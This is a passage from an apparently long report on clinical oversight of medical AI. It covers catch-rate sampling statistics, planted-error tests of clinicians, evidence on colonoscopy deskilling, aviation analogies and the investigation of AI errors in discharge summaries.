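| Clinician disagreed | 4,000 | 1,400 | 400 | 140 | 10 |
| Clinician agreed, output marked doubtful | 6,000 | 420 | 600 | 42 | 10 |
| Clinician agreed, output not marked | 90,000 | 180 | 1,000 | 2 | 90 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 184 | |

With 2,000 reviews, about half as many as before, the estimate is about as precise. But the hospital can't simply divide the 140 caught errors by the 184 found, which would give 76%. The sample contains one in ten of the disagreements and only one in 90 of the unmarked agreements, so caught errors are over-represented. Each error has to count for the number of outputs that the case represents:

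(140 × 10) ÷ (140 × 10 + 42 × 10 + 2 × 90) = 1,400 ÷ 2,000 = 70%

Without this reweighting, the hospital could produce almost any catch rate by choosing which cases to review. The rate would be zero if it reviewed only agreements and 100% if it reviewed only disagreements, because every error it found among the disagreements would be one that a clinician had caught.

The hospital should review the third group even though 1,000 reviews turn up only two errors, because it contains the errors that neither the clinician nor the monitoring system noticed. This group also largely determines how precise the estimated catch rate is. The estimate would be 77% if the experts happened to find no errors there and 64% if they found four. The hospital should therefore publish a range that reflects this uncertainty and assign any extra reviews to this group.

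The savings depend on how well the monitoring system marks errors. In the example, it marks 420 of the 600 errors that clinicians missed, and a weaker system would leave more errors in the large third group. A language model could also do the marking by reading each case and estimating whether the output was wrong. The model might make mistakes or keep applying outdated medical standards, so *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends audit logs, version tracking and regular re-validation. If the hospital uses the model only to choose cases for human review and then reweights the results, the model's mistakes make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

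The experts' own mistakes are more serious, as they were for clinician A. If they again misjudge a random 2% of cases, they will mark about 79 good outputs in the original sample of 4,050 as errors, along with about 79 real errors, and the measured catch rate will fall from 70% to about 36%. A second expert should therefore check every case the first marks as an error, which adds only about 160 reviews to the 4,050.

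Tracking the catch rate over time is harder than measuring it once. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing each suspected decline as a formal hypothesis, and lists the shortage of expert-labelled cases as an open problem. As in the proposed trial, detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 AI errors from each period, or about 17,500 random reviews per period here. Detecting a fall to 40% takes only about 40 errors per period, or 2,000 reviews. Routine monitoring will therefore probably detect a breakdown in review, but not a slow decline over a few months.

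These figures apply to a whole department. A radiologist who reads 3,000 AI-assisted scans a year would see about 60 AI errors, too few for a precise estimate even if experts reviewed every scan. Measuring individuals within a reasonable time would require planted errors, wrong outputs that the hospital deliberately inserts under safeguards.

### Who holds the data and who pays

No single organisation automatically has the whole record. The manufacturer knows what changed in each version of the software and may hold the confidence scores. The hospital has the patient's notes, the clinician's response and the outcome, although part of the outcome may be recorded at another hospital if the patient later goes there. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that hospitals and manufacturers explicitly divide the monitoring duties when they agree the purchase. For research on judgement,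 the contract should at least give the hospital the software version that produced each output, notice of every update and the right to export the logs.

Fang and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring manufacturers to support monitoring as a condition of deployment. They also propose that an independent body oversee monitoring, because manufacturers are often reluctant to reveal how their models work. In radiology this could be the American College of Radiology, which accredits imaging departments and has started to develop an accreditation process for AI. An outside body could compare hospitals, but it would need safeguards for patients' and clinicians' data.

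The 2,000 reviews in the example would take about 333 hours. At $120 an hour, the figure that Shah and colleagues use for a physician's time, a single estimate of the catch rate would cost about $40,000, not counting the second expert's checks or the work of building the record. That is about twice what Stanford pays each year in model fees for the ChatEHR chat interface (about $20,000). It is also less than 2% of the $2.2 million in physicians' time that Shah and colleagues think the interface could save each year, an estimate that assumes each query saves ten minutes.

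A small hospital would find this much harder. The number of errors needed for a given precision hardly depends on the hospital's size, unless that number is a large share of all the errors it has. With 5,000 outputs a year and 2% of them wrong, a hospital would have only about 100 errors, and would have to review a large share of its cases to find enough of them. IHI reports that most health systems do not yet have the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring. *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds that most deployed tools are never systematically re-evaluated, and that few funders or regulators pay for or require re-evaluation.

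Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* that regulators and payers give little reward for showing that a tool works in real care. A hospital that monitors carefully therefore bears a cost that less careful hospitals avoid. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and one of Jain's co-authors, described the financial worry about AI to Scientific American: "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?" Payers could change the incentive by including monitoring in the price they pay for a tool, or by refusing to pay for high-risk tools that aren't monitored.

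Sharing the work would also reduce the cost. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that a central team monitor the tasks language models do across an organisation, such as summarising records, instead of leaving each department to monitor its own uses. The team could spot a weakness that affects hundreds of uses at once, though it would respond less closely to each department's needs. Hospitals could share test cases and lists of known errors. They can't share a catch rate, because it depends on each department's staff and workload, and an average across 20 wards could hide one where nobody checks the output.

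## Testing clinicians with planted errors and without AI

If a radiologist meets about 60 AI errors a year, her hospital has too little evidence to judge how well she catches them, and it can learn more by testing her directly. Planted errors show whether she catches wrong outputs during ordinary work. Tests of unaided performance, in which she does the same task without the AI, show whether she still has the skill to recognise an error. She could pass either test and fail the other, because a skilled radiologist may stop looking when the software is nearly always right, and a conscientious one may study every scan without recognising the tumour.

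### Airport threats and disguised samples

Airport baggage screeners almost never see a bomb, so the number they find is a poor measure of how well they look. To test them, threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software then tells the screener that the threat was fictitious if she raised the alarm, or what she missed if she let the bag through. Supervisors use the results to see which weapons screeners overlook and who needs more training.

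In a similar practice called proficiency testing, an outside body sends medical laboratories samples whose contents it knows and checks their results. Staff usually know which samples are tests and may handle them more carefully than patients' samples. In a blind test, the sample arrives under an invented name with an ordinary request form, so the result reflects routine work, including any mistakes in labelling and reporting. The US government's workplace drug-testing programme uses blind samples.

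Open tests are easier to run. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK's diabetic retinopathy screening programme, which regularly measures how accurately its graders detect eye damage in people with diabetes. The paper calls this a rare example, because most clinicians face no comparable test after their specialty exams.

A planted AI error would be disguised, like a blind sample, and followed by immediate feedback, as in airport screening. It would also let researchers observe what a clinician does when the advice is wrong, which is the subject of the counterfactual test. The danger is that someone might treat a patient based on the planted error.

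### A safe clinical version

The safest planted error concerns a patient who does not exist. Suppose that a physician approves antibiotic orders remotely for several wards, with software recommending the drug. The hospital adds an invented patient whose record mentions a severe reaction to penicillin, and the software recommends amoxicillin. The test could work as follows:

1. A committee that includes clinicians, pharmacists and patient representatives approves the case in advance. Two experts independently confirm that the advice is wrong and that the record contains enough information to show it.
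2. The case appears among the physician's ordinary work. The software intercepts any order, message or referral that results, before it reaches the pharmacy or anyone else.
3. As soon as the physician responds, the screen tells her that this was a test, what the error was and whether she caught it. If she does not respond within a set time, the software withdraws the case.
4. A quality team stores the result outside patients' records and staff files. Managers see only the department's results and may not use them for discipline.

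Interception works only if every action passes through the software. A physician who phones a nurse to ask for amoxicillin bypasses the software. The hospital should therefore begin with tasks that clinicians complete entirely on screen, such as reading scans, and try the block with dummy orders before the first test. It should also keep test cases out of its billing, statistics and the data it uses to retrain the software.

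Invented patients don't work on a ward where the physician knows every patient, so the hospital would have to attach wrong advice to a real one. This is much riskier because the physician might change the treatment or alarm the family before seeing the message that the error was planted. Simulation is better for such decisions, at least until the hospital has a long record of successfully intercepting planted errors. Planted errors are also unsuitable in emergencies, when even a minute spent on an invented patient could delay care for a real one.

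To test for errors of omission, the hospital can take an archived scan with a confirmed tumour, give it a new name and remove the software's mark. If the radiologist reports the scan as clear, she has missed a tumour that the software also appeared to miss. The test uses an archived scan because hiding a correct mark on a current patient's scan would be indefensible.

The ban on discipline also protects the accuracy of the test results, because clinicians who fear for their jobs have a reason to warn colleagues about test cases and to look for signs of a fake patient instead of a wrong recommendation. If a clinician repeatedly misses planted errors, the hospital still has to act, but it can do so with training and a second reader. It should state in writing beforehand when it will take these steps.

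### How many tests are enough

Suppose a radiologist faces 29 planted errors and catches them all. If she really missed 10% of such errors, her chance of a perfect score would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Since that is below 5%, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 10%. For any maximum miss rate *m*, the number of tests needed with no misses is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − m), rounded up

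One miss raises the number considerably. The last column shows how often a clinician who misses only 1% of errors would get a perfect score.

| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss | Chance of a perfect score at a true miss rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 75% |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 55% |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 5% |

A clinician can therefore fail the 29-test standard by bad luck. One whose true miss rate is 5%, half the limit, passes only 23% of the time. The hospital also has to fix the number of tests in advance. If it keeps testing until a clinician catches 29 errors in a row, even a careless one will eventually pass.

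The experiments with wrong advice suggest that few clinicians are likely to come close to a perfect score. For most departments, the more useful result is an estimate of the miss rate with its margin of error. A department that misses nine of 29 planted errors has an observed miss rate of 31%, but its true rate could be from about 17% to 49%.

The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Twenty-nine versions of the penicillin case are close to one test repeated 29 times, and they don't show whether a clinician would catch a wrong dose. The tests also aren't independent if the first physician to see a case describes it to the others. The hospital therefore needs a large and changing library of cases. It also should not pool results from several clinicians as if they were one person, because a department with nine perfect reviewers and one who misses every error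 would have an average miss rate of only 10%.

It is harder to make the planted errors representative, because the obvious source is past AI errors, and a hospital knows only about the ones somebody noticed. The subtlest errors would be missing from the test library. Experts can find some of them by reviewing a random sample of AI outputs, which also provides a check on the whole library. If a department catches 90% of planted errors but only 70% of the real errors that experts find, the planted ones are too easy.

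### Why people miss rare errors

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. This is partly because their attention falls, which is the automation complacency that AHRQ describes. But even reviewers who stay attentive can catch a smaller share of errors, because a sensible reviewer needs stronger evidence to believe that a reliable tool has made a mistake.

Signal detection theory shows how large this second effect could be. The table assumes a reviewer with a constant sensitivity (d′) of 2 who always uses the best threshold for the tool's error rate.

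| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate if both mistakes are equally harmful | Catch rate if accepting wrong advice is ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 46% | 85% |
| 1% | 10% | 44% |

She can tell right advice from wrong equally well in every row. Real reviewers learn from experience how often a tool is wrong, so they are likely to shift somewhat in this direction even though they do not calculate thresholds.

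This is a problem for planted errors, because each one makes errors less rare. A radiologist who reads 3,000 scans a year with software that is wrong on 0.2% of them will see six errors. If the hospital plants 59 more, she will see about 65, roughly 11 times as many. She will probably become more suspicious, and the test will then overstate how well she checked the software's results before testing began. The distortion is greatest for the most accurate tools, which also make too few natural errors to study.

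If planting is permanent, a radiologist who expects tests should catch more real errors, but her extra suspicion would also lead her to reject more correct outputs. For the last column of the table, suppose planting makes a reviewer treat a tool with a 1% error rate as if it were wrong 10% of the time. Among 1,000 real outputs, she would catch about four more of the ten errors but reject about 154 more correct outputs. Patients would be worse off even if each missed error counted ten times as much as each rejected correct output. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because she would learn from immediate disclosure that most of the errors she sees are tests.

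A low planting rate avoids most of the distortion but takes longer. At one planted error per 300 scans, this radiologist would see ten a year and need about six years to reach 59. A department of 20 such radiologists would reach 59 in less than four months and 299 in about 18 months. Planted errors are therefore better suited to measuring departments than individuals.

Hospitals could also measure the distortion by randomly assigning departments to different planting rates, such as one error per 1,000, 300 or 100 outputs, and comparing the catch rates. If the catch rates differ little, frequent planting doesn't distort the measurement much. If they rise steeply as planting becomes more frequent, researchers can use the trend to estimate how well clinicians review when nobody is testing them.

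### The Polish colonoscopy study

Planted errors do not show whether a clinician who misses an error could have recognised it. The best-known evidence about how well clinicians perform without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

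Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software was on only on randomly chosen days. The researchers looked back at examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system in place. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

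| | Without AI, before its introduction | Without AI, after its introduction | With AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

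The centres used AI on randomly chosen days after introducing it, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after its introduction, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for age and sex would not remove every difference between the earlier and later patients, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients examined without AI.

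The last column of the table makes this explanation more plausible. With the AI switched on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the AI should have made up for some or all of the loss, since earlier trials suggested it would raise detection by about a fifth. A change in patients would lower both later figures and still leave a modest benefit from the AI. A general loss of attention could do the same, so the figures do not rule out an effect on the doctors.

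Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacked withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Faster inspections in the second period could have lowered detection on their own.

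*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which collects the published objections, argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either the average number of adenomas per examination or the number of advanced ones. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study was too small to show whether that was chance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that doctors could have missed many more of them without a statistically significant change.

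Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because a specialist with decades of experience is unlikely to forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by showing the doctors the same recorded examinations before and after the AI arrived. A doctor who still finds every adenoma in a test but finds fewer at work has an attention problem, which more training in recognising adenomas will not fix.

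### Later studies

Two later publications found no overall decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

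| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. But the experienced doctors' result is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

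The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI while the Norwegian doctors gave it up completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone. Their measure left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could not show whether doctors had become worse at finding those. The less experienced doctors were also still learning. Their examinations in the last phase took place on average 17 months later than those in the first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. Three of the seven contributed only 14 to 25 examinations to the last phase.

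Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved further. This study shares the Norwegian one's weakness, since three years of practice could conceal a harmful effect.

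A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors in Okumura and colleagues' data found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the AI, with a cancer detection rate more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study did not assign patients to rooms at random, so the rooms without AI may also have had sicker patients. Either way, a stable adenoma detection rate is not enough to show that doctors still find the most serious growths.

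The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence on skill retention in only one study, the Polish one. With the Norwegian and Japanese results included, the evidence is mixed, and all of it comes from one procedure. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and test everyone unaided at the start, during the year and after it. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 825 unaided examinations in each group, and more because examinations by the same doctor tend to be similar. The trial should record withdrawal times and the size of every growth.

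### Losing a skill, never learning it and learning it wrong

All of the Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before they used AI, so the risk for them was deskilling, the loss of a skill they once had. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) distinguishes deskilling from two other problems. In never-skilling, a trainee fails to acquire a skill because the AI did the work she would have learned from. In mis-skilling, a clinician adopts the AI's errors or biases.

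According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), there is no direct evidence yet of never-skilling among clinical trainees, and it may be harder to detect than deskilling because there is no decline to measure. A trainee who never learned to read a chest X-ray has no better earlier score for comparison, and her results with AI may look excellent until the AI is unavailable.

Evidence from outside medicine suggests the risk is real. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice, then worse than a control group once they had to work alone. An AI tutor that guided students through the work largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those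 who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the AI may not account for the whole gap. The users' scores with AI were also too high to show how well they would do without it, so a test of skill has to take place after the help ends.

Mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a clinician's career. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that even an experienced clinician may know little about a particular condition, and can then learn something wrong about it from the software. For example, a dermatologist whose software often labels one harmless rash as an infection may start to make the same mistake when working without it. A general test of her skill could miss this if it contained only a few cases of that rash. Planted errors could also teach wrong lessons, which is another reason to disclose them immediately.

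| Problem | Whom to study | Comparison | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Qualified clinicians who could do the task before AI | The same clinicians' unaided scores over time, alongside a group without AI | Scores fall more in the group with AI |
| Never-skilling | Trainees at the start of training | Trainees with early access to AI and trainees with later access, assigned at random | The early-access group does worse unaided at the end of training |
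| Mis-skilling | Clinicians whose AI has a known, repeated error | Similar clinicians who used a version without that error | The first group repeats the AI's error when working alone |

Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals might restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. That would help trainees learn, but they could miss more polyps in the meantime. In the Norwegian results, the less experienced doctors were the ones the AI helped, and they found relevant polyps in 39.5% of examinations with it and 31.9% without it. If the hospital can spare a supervisor to check each unaided examination, that would protect patients while the trainee learns. If it can't, trainees could commit to an answer before the AI's marks appear.

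### Lessons from aviation

As autopilots improved, some pilots became so dependent on them that they lost the confidence to fly manually, and the airline industry responded with rules for practice and training. Ong and colleagues, who include eye doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, propose similar measures for medicine. They argue from experience and present no new data, so each measure still needs testing.

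The first is a minimum amount of unaided practice. Airlines encourage pilots to fly manually on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. A clinician would similarly do a share of her cases without AI. Choosing easy cases keeps patients safe but inflates her score, so a hospital that wants to measure her skill has to choose the cases at random.

The AI could also run silently and show its result after the clinician has answered but before the patient leaves. This protects the patient, but it may change how the clinician works. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. To measure her unaided work accurately, testers should use a safeguard she doesn't know about or cannot rely on, such as a second human reader for a random share of cases.

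Regular benchmarking, as in the UK retinopathy programme, would show whether clinicians' skills change over time. It is the most practical proposal because a hospital can use recorded cases with known answers, and no patient goes without the tool. The first test should take place before the AI is introduced, to provide a baseline. However, people try harder when they know they are being tested, so a benchmark measures what clinicians can do rather than what they usually do. It would probably miss a lapse in attention like the one Budzyń and colleagues suspect. Ong and colleagues also suggest tracking how often clinicians agree with the AI, but agreement alone does not show whether they reviewed its recommendations carefully or accepted them passively.

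Simulations can test how clinicians respond to AI failures that would be too dangerous to plant in real care. In a mock operating theatre, the software that controls the anaesthetic could misread the patient's blood pressure, and the team would have to notice and take over. The European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, or 16 hours a year on average. Few hospitals could release every clinician for that long, so they would have to reserve simulation for the most dangerous failures. It is also unclear how well the lessons last. The physicians who followed wrong advice from ChatGPT had completed a 20-hour course on AI. A hospital could test whether simulation training has a lasting effect by giving it to a random half of its staff and comparing both halves on planted errors six months later.

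"Surprise breaks" from AI would test whether a whole department can cope without it. They might reveal that too few radiologists are on duty to read every scan, which tests of individual clinicians would not show. But switching off a useful tool without warning could harm patients, especially if the hospital has cut staff because of it. The department should start with announced breaks at quiet times, with extra staff and a rule for turning the AI back on if a queue builds up. Researchers can also study outages that happen anyway. A break does not test whether clinicians notice a faulty AI, because everyone can see that it is off.

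Aviation is an encouraging precedent but not a guarantee. In 2013, an Asiana Airlines crew approaching San Francisco did not realise they had set the automatic throttle incorrectly, and the aircraft lost too much speed and crashed. Flight automation also has clearer limits than much clinical AI. For example, pilots may not use an automatic landing system above its maximum crosswind. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no comparable boundary and can be confidently wrong without warning, so clinicians cannot just learn a list of conditions in which to take over.

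### Which skills are worth testing

Some skills may not be worth preserving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery "don't know how to open the abdomen" when something goes wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. If AI follows the same course, clinicians could spend hours practising without it to preserve a skill they no longer need.

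When doctors switch off the AI to practise, their patients can also get worse care, and might reasonably object. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. At 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while at the control facilities it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%.

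However, the harm from a small amount of practice without AI may be tolerable. The difference between the two changes is 4.9 percentage points, so a doctor who does 15 of 300 colonoscopies a year without AI would miss adenomas in fewer than one extra patient a year (15 × 4.9% ≈ 0.7). Most adenomas never become cancer. Practice on recorded scans makes more sense for brain bleeds, where one miss can be fatal.

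Chehade's example also differs from AI review. Surgeons could stop learning to open the abdomen because they had another way to handle complications, but when a hospital relies on a radiologist to catch the software's errors, her ability to read the scan is the backup. If she loses it, she may still sign every report, but she can no longer tell when the software is wrong. However, reviewers do not need every skill that the AI has replaced. A physician needs to recognise an implausible drug dose, but need not be able to calculate doses quickly by hand.

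In Tanner's report, Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills clinicians need to retain. A reasonable rule is to test a skill if the hospital still relies on it, either to catch the AI's errors or to care for patients when the AI is unavailable. The first skills tested should be those whose loss could cause serious harm before anyone else could step in. The table applies this rule to four hypothetical cases.

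| Skill | Does the hospital still rely on it? | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bleed on a brain scan | Yes, both to check the software and to work during an outage at night | Unaided reading of recorded scans, and planted errors |
| Finding growths during a colonoscopy | Yes, because the software marks only what the doctor brings into view | Unaided examinations on random days, with withdrawal times |
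| Measuring a tumour's volume by hand | Only to notice a result that is clearly wrong | Planted measurements with large errors |
| Calculating a sepsis score by hand | No, if staff can recognise a deteriorating patient without the score | Recognition of the patient's condition, not the arithmetic |

The answers will change as tools and staffing change, so the hospital should review its list whenever it gives the software more autonomy. If it lets a skill lapse, it must stop counting the clinician's review as protection against errors that only that skill could catch, and add another safeguard, such as a specialist who keeps the skill or tighter limits on what the software may do.

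## Investigating failures and near misses

Real cases can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to include in tests with planted errors. These cases include near misses, in which someone stops an error in time or the error reaches the patient without doing harm. But a hospital can investigate only the cases it hears about, and it is much more likely to hear about some kinds of failure than others.

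### Four kinds of event

| Event | Example | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | A physician approves amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy | An incident report, if the patient has a reaction and someone connects it with the advice |
| Wrong advice caught | The physician notices the allergy and chooses another drug | An override in the software's log, but seldom a report, because nothing happened to the patient |
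| Right advice rejected | A nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert | A report of late treatment, which may not mention the alert |
| Problem missed by both | The software leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist reports the scan as clear | None until someone finds the tumour, perhaps years later at another hospital |

Incident systems mostly collect harmful failures. They omit most of the AI errors that clinicians caught and most of the accepted errors that did no harm, so nobody can use their data to calculate the share of errors that clinicians catch.

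Staff may also report less as they get used to a tool. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 28 physicians at a European university hospital tried for a month. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. The volume of feedback fell after the pilot, which Yuksel attributes to routine use. A hospital that receives no complaints about an AI tool therefore can't assume the tool has stopped making mistakes.

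Errors that clinicians catch deserve more attention than they get. The hospital can learn from them without a patient being harmed, and the clinician can still explain how they spotted the error. If a physician says she noticed the penicillin allergy only because she remembered the patient's rash from last year, the hospital knows that its record did not help her. A quality team could interview clinicians about a few randomly chosen overrides each week instead of waiting for them to file a report.

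### Errors that doctors missed in discharge summaries

A discharge summary records what staff found, what they did and what should happen next. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an October 2026 medRxiv preprint on a trial at one paediatric emergency department. For each of 153 children, researchers randomly chose whether doctors would assemble the discharge documents from standard templates or review a draft from a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

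The two main types of error in the drafts were unsupported additions (statements with no basis in the child's record) and wrongly expanded abbreviations. The intervals in the table treat each error as independent, although several may have come from the same draft.

| Type of error | In the drafts | Caught by doctors | Left in the final record | Catch rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% (61% to 93%) |
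| Wrong expansion | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% (13% to 48%) |

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), but most of the wrong expansions survived, so a high edit rate does not prove careful review. None of the discrepancies in the final records was seriously consequential, according to the study's ratings, but with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be about 5%. Because no harm occurred, an ordinary incident system would probably have recorded none of these 44 errors, which the researchers found by comparing the drafts with the final records.

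An investigator would first ask what the doctor could see. Suppose a doctor examines a child and writes "abdomen NAD" ("no abnormality detected"), which the model expands to "no acute distress". The draft now omits the normal abdominal finding, but nothing in it looks wrong. An invented symptom is easier to spot, because the doctor can ask herself whether the child had it. AHRQ lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of human review, since people check an output less thoroughly when it fits what they already suspect. If the child seemed comfortable during the examination, the doctor will readily believe "no acute distress".

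The next step is to find out how long she had. Yesil reports no review times, so the investigator would need the department's logs. If a draft contains 15 expansions and comparing each with the original note takes eight seconds, a full check takes two minutes. A doctor who discharges 25 children in a shift would need 50 minutes. If the department had allowed no time for this, the doctors could not have checked every expansion, however conscientious they were.

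The investigator should also use the screen as the doctors did. A finished page of prose with a "sign" button encourages a reader to correct the style and remove whatever looks out of place. If the original abbreviation appeared beside each expansion, a doctor could compare the two without opening another window. The 48 edited drafts suggest that doctors were willing to change the text, so the problem may have been that they had no easy way to see which words to doubt.

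The signing doctor could stop an individual document, but knowing who could stop the software is just as important. A doctor who noticed the "NAD" error on Monday might have corrected it and moved on, and her colleagues would have faced the same error on Tuesday. Someone on each shift needs to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to turn off the expansion of abbreviations without waiting for a committee. Other readers of the notes matter too, because errors spread into handoffs, billing codes and later decisions, as Ekstrom (2026) points out in *Beyond Time Saved*. A family doctor or a specialist may therefore act on the mistake weeks afterwards.

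Finally, the investigator should look for the same error elsewhere, first by searching the department's other drafts for every expansion of "NAD". Expanding an abbreviation wrongly could have much worse consequences on another ward. "MS", for example, can stand for morphine sulphate or magnesium sulphate. Published studies can suggest other errors to look for. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current software, but they are a good reason to check the paediatric drafts for omissions as well.

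Having doctors write every summary themselves would not necessarily be safer. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *JAMA Network Open* study in which physicians reviewed 645 AI drafts and 649 clinicians' summaries from five London sites. They scored 26.2% of the AI drafts and 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries at 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information. The patients had a median age of 46 and the reviewers were not treating them, so the result may not apply to a children's emergency department. An investigator should still count the errors in the 59 documents that doctors prepared without AI before recommending a return to templates.

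### Three methods applied to the same case

Root cause analysis starts from a single event. A team interviews the people involved, reconstructs what happened and keeps asking why each step happened until it reaches causes the hospital can change. In the hypothetical "NAD" case, the doctor signed because the text looked right. It looked right because the screen hid the original abbreviation, and the model chose the wrong meaning because nobody had given it a list of local abbreviations.

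With this method, the team would probably find the missing list, but it would not find the trial's other wrong expansions unless it looked for them. The analysis might also never take place, since hospitals usually reserve it for serious harm. A hurried team may stop at "the doctor did not read carefully" and identify nothing else the hospital could change.

A team carries out failure mode and effects analysis before launch. They list each step and the ways it could fail, then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get a priority number. The next table uses invented scores to show how the trial's results would affect such an analysis.

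| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection, as first guessed | First priority | Difficulty of detection, after the trial | New priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 6 | 5 | 3 | 90 | 3 | 90 |
| Wrong expansion | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 | 8 | 160 |

The team had assumed that doctors would catch both errors easily. Once it learns that they catch about a quarter of wrong expansions, that failure moves to the top of the list. The method's main weakness is that the scores are often guesses, and an overly optimistic guess about how often reviewers catch errors can hide the most important risk. The method also covers only failures that the team thinks of. Ekstrom suggests several failures to add for software that listens to consultations, including a missed warning symptom, an inflated list of diagnoses and a statement attributed to the wrong speaker.

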